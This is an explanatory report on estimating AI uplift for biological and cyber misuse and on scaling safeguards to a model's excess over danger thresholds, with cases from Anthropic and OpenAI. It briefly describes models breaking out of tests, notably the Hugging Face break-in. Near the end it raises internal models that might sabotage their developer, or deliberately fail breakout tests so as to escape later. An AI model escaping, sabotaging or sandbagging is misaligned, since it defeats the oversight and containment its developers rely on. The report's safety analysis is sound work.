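Vaccaro and colleagues propose using the results of past trials to predict uplift for new models:

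U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here U is the uplift ratio, people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. Each B is a benchmark score, and each β is how much uplift has changed with that score. Researchers would fit a separate equation for each field, such as biology or cybersecurity. They could then estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and run human trials only as spot checks or when the estimate exceeded a set level.

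There is little data to fit such an equation. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of published trials contains only nine uplift ratios, all from written tasks. Three are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and range from 1.3 to 2.1. Even the two from trials in which people drafted plans to acquire biological weapons differed, at 1.5 and 2.1. The model's benchmark scores were presumably the same each time, so no equation based on them could have predicted both results. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which ones predict uplift.

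The method would also fail as benchmarks became saturated. Suppose uplift has risen by 0.5 for every 10 points on a test. If the current model scores 95%, the next model can gain at most 5 points, so the predicted uplift could rise by only 0.25, however much the next model improved.

The uplift a model gives its users can also change while its test scores stay the same. Hindustan Times reports that recent models score 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test on their own, compared with 28% for novices using AI. The novices used somewhat older models, but training novices better or giving them a better interface could also narrow the gap without any change in the model.

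People have not predicted uplift well either, as the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected for Active Site's trial showed.

Spot checks would help, but only if researchers ran some of them on models with low predictions. If they run trials only when the prediction is high, they won't discover when a low prediction is wrong. For now, the equation would be more useful for choosing which model to test next than for deciding that a model is safe, especially if the model has open weights, because its developer couldn't correct a mistake after releasing it.

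### Participants, unguarded models and accidents

A trial can leave its participants with skills that they could misuse. Across both of Active Site's groups, 23 people got cells to produce the harmless virus, a skill they keep after the trial ends. The team limited this hazard by using harmless materials and keeping the tasks separate, so that the product of one task did not feed into the next. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this made the trial less realistic.

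An independent review board approved the trial. Such boards exist mainly to protect participants, so the team also consulted an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. The published eligibility criteria included age, laboratory experience and willingness to follow safety rules, but did not mention background checks. The trial probably added little danger, since many biology students learn the same techniques.

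The hazard would be greater in Righetti's gold-standard trial, because anyone who succeeded would know how to make a virus from start to finish in a makeshift laboratory. Participants would also have to get past suppliers' checks on customers. A test that comes closer to the real danger is stronger evidence, but participants also learn more of what an attacker needs.

If researchers ask experts to design something new and dangerous with AI, and the experts succeed, the test itself has created a hazard. Righetti argues in a METR essay that this kind of trial needs more careful oversight.

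Testers also have to give people access to models without the usual safeguards, because otherwise a poor result might only mean that the model refused to help. In Active Site's trial, 77 people used models without safety classifiers. They could do so only during sessions, on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied, and software recorded what they did. But the rules barred them from studying the tasks at home, which a determined attacker would do. The researchers depended on the companies whose models they were testing, because only those companies could switch off the classifiers.

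Laboratory accidents are a familiar hazard, and Active Site used standard measures against them, including safety training and a biosafety committee. A newer hazard is that AI systems can break out of a test. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* describes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as the first reported case of leading models breaching an outside company during their developer's own tests.

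One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, later failed to solve Zero Energy. The other was more capable and may have done most of the work. Even so, testers can't assume a model is too weak to escape just because it fails their hardest range.

The usual precaution is to isolate the test network, as AISI did by giving the models in Zero Energy no internet access. Isolation makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker can download tools and look things up. The barrier around the test also has to be more secure than the network inside it, or a model that defeats the network may get out.

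### Materials and results that could help an attacker

A realistic test of weapons knowledge may contain the knowledge it tests for. A set of questions with correct answers could serve as a manual, and a detailed marking scheme could show an attacker which mistakes to avoid. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an essay on how companies should test their models, recommends sharing such materials privately with governments, other developers and outside evaluators. Companies could also publish a small, partly random sample of them.

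A small sample can show whether a test is generally well made. If 10% of a 300-question test were flawed, a random sample of 20 questions would have almost a 90% chance of including at least one flawed question. But the company would have to leave the most dangerous questions out of the sample. Those matter most for a rule-in result, and outsiders would have to trust someone else's judgment of them.

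A stand-in task with a harmless product also lets researchers publish much more. Active Site released its analysis code and statistical plan, and Rodriguez and colleagues could describe participants' mistakes in detail. However, a stand-in task is a less realistic test.

Publishing a pass can also show attackers which model to use. Active Site's advisory board considered the risks of publishing the results and authorised their release. In cybersecurity, the National Cyber Security Centre published its advice to defenders on the same day as the Zero Energy results. Organisations therefore had some help as soon as attackers could learn what the models could do, but defenders need much longer to install updates and replace old equipment than attackers need to read a report.

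Some developers redact the sensitive parts of an evaluation, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed. Redaction especially weakens a rule-in evaluation, because sceptics have less reason to accept evidence they can't examine.

Companies may also leave out details for reasons unrelated to security. Four of the nine uplift evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed did not give the number of participants, and only one of the nine made its data available. The number of participants would be of little use to an attacker. For details that are sensitive, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government institutes keep a secure register of study plans, so that independent reviewers could check each plan before the study began without making its methods public.

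### Who pays for a test that brings bad news

A company that pays for a rule-in evaluation may be funding evidence against its own product. If the model passes, the company may need to take the burdensome precautions that Righetti describes, which also disadvantage people who would have benefited from the model.

The price of a rule-in test can be small compared with the costs a company faces if its model passes. Suppose a trial costs $2 million, there is a 20% chance that the model passes, and a pass would cost the company $100 million in delays and safeguards. The expected cost of the result is $20 million, ten times the price of the trial, so making the trial cheaper would barely change the company's incentive to avoid it.

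A company may still have reasons to pay for a rule-in test. If it has adopted strict safeguards as a precaution, it might learn that it can relax them. Early warning could also help it avoid a disaster it would be blamed for. A company with safeguards ready also has less to lose if the test shows that its model exceeds the danger threshold. Righetti's METR essay recommends developing safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, since the filters that block dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to build.

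Developers can also share the cost. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, was one of Active Site's three funders, along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. If six companies split the $1.9 million equally, each would pay about $320,000, and all would benefit from the same control group.

But a shared trial may not show which company's model is dangerous. Active Site's participants could switch freely between models from three developers, so its results describe the models as a group. Righetti says that adding another model for participants to use is straightforward, which is true if everyone chooses from the same set of models. To measure each model's uplift, researchers would need a separate group for each one. Three AI groups and a control group of 77 people each would require 308 participants, about twice as many as Active Site had.

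Industry funding could also give funders some control over the results. Hong and colleagues say that the funders gave advice but had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The trial found no significant uplift, so it doesn't show whether the board would authorise publication of a result that the industry would want to suppress.

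Philanthropists can provide money without having a product to protect. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that helped fund LAB-Bench, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". Vaccaro and colleagues want funders to support long-term research on uplift and offer small, fast grants when a model shows an unexpected jump in ability. Fast grants would help only if a trained team was available to use them, and trained staff are in short supply.

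Governments can keep such a team together between trials. AISI already does this for cybersecurity, and it doesn't lose sales when a model passes. A government institute can also test several companies' models in the same way and combine the results. It still depends on the companies to provide models before release and without safeguards. A government that wants its own AI industry to grow may not welcome a pass either.

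Large sums are available in the UK for related work. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, a reprint of a government announcement, describes the new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Another trial like Active Site's would take 2% of the public money. But the lab's first projects are to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, not to run uplift trials. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will also work to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, which could give it a reason to fund such trials.

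The companies are mostly contributing computing, model credits, access and technical support, which would be useful in a trial but wouldn't pay for laboratory space or for the staff whom Righetti considers the scarcest resource. Public funding also doesn't solve the larger incentive problem, because a company whose model passes still has to bear the cost of delays and safeguards. It would have less reason to avoid the test if its competitors had to take it too and accept the same duties after a pass.

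## Whether a larger excess should change safeguards

Suppose a developer decides that its new model is over the danger threshold and strengthens its safeguards. A year later it builds another model that seems to be much further over. It could keep the same safeguards, because both models are over the threshold, or strengthen them again. If keeping them is right, evaluators can stop once they know that a model is over the threshold, without measuring how far.

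### Expected harm

A rough estimate of the harm from misuse is the product of four numbers:

expected harm = N × b × s × D

Here N is the number of attempts, b is the bypass rate (the share of attempts that get past the safeguards), s is the share of those that succeed, and D is the average damage from each success. Nobody knows these numbers for a real model, so the values below are illustrative.

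Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for an attack, and 1% of them get past the safeguards. If 0.1% of those who get past succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 a year, or one a century. If a stronger model let 5% of them succeed, the expected number would be 0.5 a year, or one every two years. To bring the risk back down, the developer would have to cut the bypass rate fifty-fold, from 1% to 0.02%.

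The factor could be higher than fifty. If each attack also did twice as much damage, the bypass rate would have to fall a hundredfold. Some attacks would succeed even without the model, and its safeguards can't prevent those. If 0.05% of attempts would succeed anyway, the weaker model adds 0.005 successes a year and the stronger one adds 0.495, which is 99 times as many.

The effect of a larger excess also depends on how the safeguards fail. Each attacker might have a separate 1% chance of getting through, or there might be a 1% chance that somebody finds and shares a jailbreak (a technique for getting around the safeguards) that works for everyone. The expected number of successes is the same in both cases, but if there are many attackers, at least one success in a year is much more likely in the first case.

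| How the safeguards fail | When 0.1% succeed | When 5% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each attacker | 1% | 39% |
| For everyone at once | 0.6% | 1% |

If any safeguard failure affects everyone at once, the stronger model barely changes the chance that at least one attack succeeds. But in the rare year when the safeguards fail, there would be about 50 successful attacks instead of one.

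### The case for grading

A more capable model can raise N, s and D together, because it enables people who would not otherwise have tried, makes each of them more likely to succeed, and may make worse attacks possible. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* reflects this in its two levels of capability. The lower level, High, could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while the upper level, Critical, could create unprecedented new ones. The higher biology threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

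Some safeguards are also worth their cost only when the risk is large. Suppose a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage, and a new safeguard would halve the bypass rate. In the example above, it would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year with the weaker model and $2.5 billion with the stronger one. If the safeguard costs $200 million a year in computing, staff and blocked research, it is worth adding only for the stronger model.

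A developer with one threshold has to choose one set of safeguards for every model above it. If the developer chooses the strictest set, it may be unable to comply. For example, RAND's "SL5" standard is meant to protect model weights from top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions, and Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that meeting it is "currently not possible". If the developer chooses safeguards it can implement now, they may be too weak for the models it builds in two years.

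### The case for a single threshold

Developers can respond to a larger excess only if they can measure it. In biology they mostly can't, because of the problem of units and the saturated tests described in earlier sections. A developer that knows only that a model is probably over the threshold can't tell whether s is 0.1% or 5%.

Grading doesn't need a precise measurement if the levels are far apart. With levels at 0.1% and 5%, an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction can still distinguish them, but one that could be wrong by a factor of ten can't. Active Site's laboratory trial had small numbers but still estimated its risk ratio to within roughly a factor of three either way. The larger uncertainty is in converting success at a harmless task into success at an attack.

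A simple rule is also harder to bend, because under a graded policy a company in a hurry can argue that its model is only slightly over the threshold and needs only slightly more protection. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi makes a related criticism of the version Anthropic adopted in February 2026. He concludes that the policy rests on trust and is unlikely to bind Anthropic in any important way, because it depends on the company making a "strong argument" for safety and the company can change the text at any time.

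But simple rules have not lasted either. Anthropic's original policy made a simple promise to pause development if the company could not put the required safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels. A company can also keep a threshold but change what crossing it requires, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its stricter security standard had to withstand. Anthropic explained that the biological danger came mainly from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft.

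Part of the disagreement disappears if the fixed line is on risk instead of capability, a distinction the Frontier Model Forum draws in its guidance on biosafety. For example, a promise to keep the expected number of successful attacks below 0.01 a year is one simple rule, but it requires stronger safeguards every time s rises. However, outsiders would have to check estimates of N, b and s, which is harder than checking whether a company has installed a particular control.

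### ASL-3 and the models that followed

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not determined whether the model required them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says that, because of better test scores, the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

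The protections covered a narrow set of dangers. Classifiers screened requests and answers and blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were meant to stop extended help with a whole project, especially through jailbreaks that would work on many questions in a row. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone could look up. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The weights are so large that these limits would make stealing them take a long time.

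This supports the view that precaution can substitute for a rule-in result. Anthropic didn't need to know whether Opus 4 was over the threshold, let alone by how much. Starting early also gave it time to refine the protections before they were essential, and it later judged that they had been feasible without undue burden.

However, the same precaution then had to cover much stronger models. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It thought that without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, Anthropic kept the previous version's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1, although the new model was more capable and Anthropic was somewhat uncertain that it was below CB-2.

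Keeping the same safeguards could be reasonable if they were already strong enough for both models. To find out, Anthropic would need to know the bypass rate. By the formula used earlier for ruling out a success rate, testers would need 299 failed attempts in a row to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 15,000 to show that it is below 0.02%. Automation makes that many attempts practical. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had met its goal of building an automated system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. But thousands of automated attempts may resemble one another, and a real attacker needs only one method that the system never tried.

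### Intermediate warning levels

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that thresholds like CB-2 bias companies towards deciding that a model has not crossed them. A company can reach that decision by pointing to one step that is missing or uncertain, but to decide that the model has crossed the threshold, it needs evidence of something close to complete weapons development, which it can't ethically test.

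The essay's solution is to keep the existing thresholds and add warning levels below them. Each level would be tied to something a company can measure, such as how long people take to complete a task in an uplift trial or how often they have to correct the model. The company would decide in advance what each level required. Partial evidence would then count in favour of stronger safeguards, and the company would have to justify not adding them.

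This answers the complaint that graded rules are easy to bend, because the company would choose its levels before seeing the results, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem. The essay doesn't propose specific levels, and each new level would have its own borderline cases, like the "zone of ambiguity" around CB-1. How long people take also depends on the task and the participants, as Anthropic's very different estimates of working days saved in June and November showed.

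Anthropic has moved partly in the opposite direction. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It now considers a fixed list of controls for future levels too rigid, and instead asks what a developer should be able to argue at each threshold and which attackers that argument should cover. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

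| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel weapons (CB-2) | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | Meet a higher standard, so that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to succeed |
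| Automated AI research | Research into extreme security, and monitoring of all its AI development | Protect against state-backed attackers and malicious insiders, including the chief executive |

The industry column is clearly graded. Anthropic's plan for CB-2 mostly extends existing protections to more uses. It allows for stronger protections but doesn't promise them. In the fifty-fold example, covering more uses would help only if attackers had been getting through in areas the classifiers didn't cover.

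The policy has fewer levels for AI research. The threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which Anthropic says it has met, and there is no further level for a tripling. The policy does suggest that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* has the clearest example of safeguards that depend on the size of the excess. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

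The April 2025 analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability, the level above High. Early in 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4.

Astra was the first test of the upper level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, increased protection for the weights, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official confirming that OpenAI had told the administration about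 the delay.

OpenAI's monitoring rules differ between the levels. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had to monitor all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it had to monitor every use with tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

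OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. It would be hard to justify this much computing power and delay for a model barely over the High threshold. But Astra's rating wasn't the only reason for these measures, because OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face.

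On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The company released it two days later with stronger protections, described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Reaching the highest level in OpenAI's framework therefore did not prevent a release, which came only 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI acknowledges that the protections will also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

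OpenAI had introduced many of the controls while it was still uncertain about its second threshold, so the firmer finding in September may have changed little. This seems to favour relying on precaution instead of measuring the excess, but precaution about a larger excess works only if the policy has a level for it. If OpenAI's framework had only one threshold, Astra and Sol would have been on the same side of it, and the framework would not have required anything more for Astra.

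### One model under different rules

A developer can also vary its safeguards by user. Anthropic began doing this with its strongest models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for everyone, and Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic made Fable's safeguards overcautious so that it could release the model quickly. The safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including some harmless ones.

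The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, work the same way, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable blocks most biology research and requests such as writing attack code. Older models answer these requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The public therefore gets a model with a smaller excess on the most dangerous subjects and the new model's full ability on everything else.

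In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says that the safeguards are just as robust. That is plausible, because a more accurate classifier can let through more harmless requests without letting through more dangerous ones. The number of blocked requests is therefore a poor measure of a safeguard's strength. A company could make its safeguards much stricter without users noticing, or weaken them and call the change an improvement in accuracy.

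Tiered access makes vetting more important. Suppose 10,000 people have access to the unrestricted version and ten of them, or one in 1,000, intend an attack. If each has a 5% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.5, as many as from all 1,000 attackers using the public version in the earlier example. With the weaker model, the same ten people would have added only 0.01. If better vetting cut the share of attackers to one in 10,000, the expected number would fall from 0.5 to 0.05. A larger excess is therefore a good reason to spend more on checking who gets access, even if the safeguards on the public version stay the same.

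Anthropic also used a safeguard that reduces the capability itself. Help Net Security reports that, during training, Anthropic limited gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models. The company says performance in those areas stayed roughly level with Opus 5.5 and related skills such as coding were unaffected. This avoids the need for a very low bypass rate, because someone who gets past every other safeguard has less capability to misuse. The approach would be harder to use in cybersecurity, where defenders want the same skills as attackers.

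### Open-weight models a few months behind

Safeguards on a closed model protect the public only until a similar model is available without them. AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months for cyber skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Users can often remove the refusals trained into an open-weight model, and the developer can't monitor or ban those users. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, the testers asked again.

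In the formula, this raises the bypass rate to 100%. If 1,000 attackers use an open-weight model and 5% of their attempts succeed, the expected number of successes is 50 a year, or about four a month. Over a five-month lag, cutting the closed model's bypass rate from 1% to 0.02% would have prevented only about 0.2 successes.

It may still be worth strengthening a closed model's safeguards as its excess grows, because 0.2 successful attacks is a great deal if each one could kill thousands of people. AISI also points out that defenders can use the months before the open-weight version arrives to prepare. It warns against applying its figures beyond cybersecurity, and the lag could be longer in biology.

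Measuring the excess also helps defenders estimate how long they have before open-weight models reach a danger threshold. If cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months and open-weight models lag by four to seven months, the best closed models have horizons about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight ones. Defenders therefore have several months when a closed model has just reached the threshold. If its horizon is three times the threshold, open-weight models have probably passed the threshold too. A yes-or-no result would not distinguish these cases. The estimate assumes that open-weight developers keep up with the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

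A single threshold makes more sense for an open-weight model, because the developer can't adjust the safeguards after release or vary them by user. The developer's main choice is whether to publish, and it has to allow for how much more capability people will get out of the model over the following years.

### Models that stay inside the company

In late November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. These are opinions, not test results, so they don't show how far the models exceed any threshold. The opinions are consistent with OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published six days before the Axios report, which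 said that the company had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Keeping a model inside the company removes most outside attackers from the formula but leaves employees, thieves and the model itself, which might try to escape or sabotage its developer's work. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and its policy also scales safeguards to the risk from the model itself. When sabotage is merely plausible, Anthropic thinks a developer may be able to rely largely on the model's limited abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need other protections, such as monitoring the model, restricting its access and checking whether it tends to deceive people.

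Containment has to withstand the model inside it, so a larger excess matters even if the model has no outside users. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and tests the isolated systems by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. The test becomes more demanding with each new model, and nobody has to measure the excess first. However, a model might deliberately fail to break out during the test so that it could escape later.
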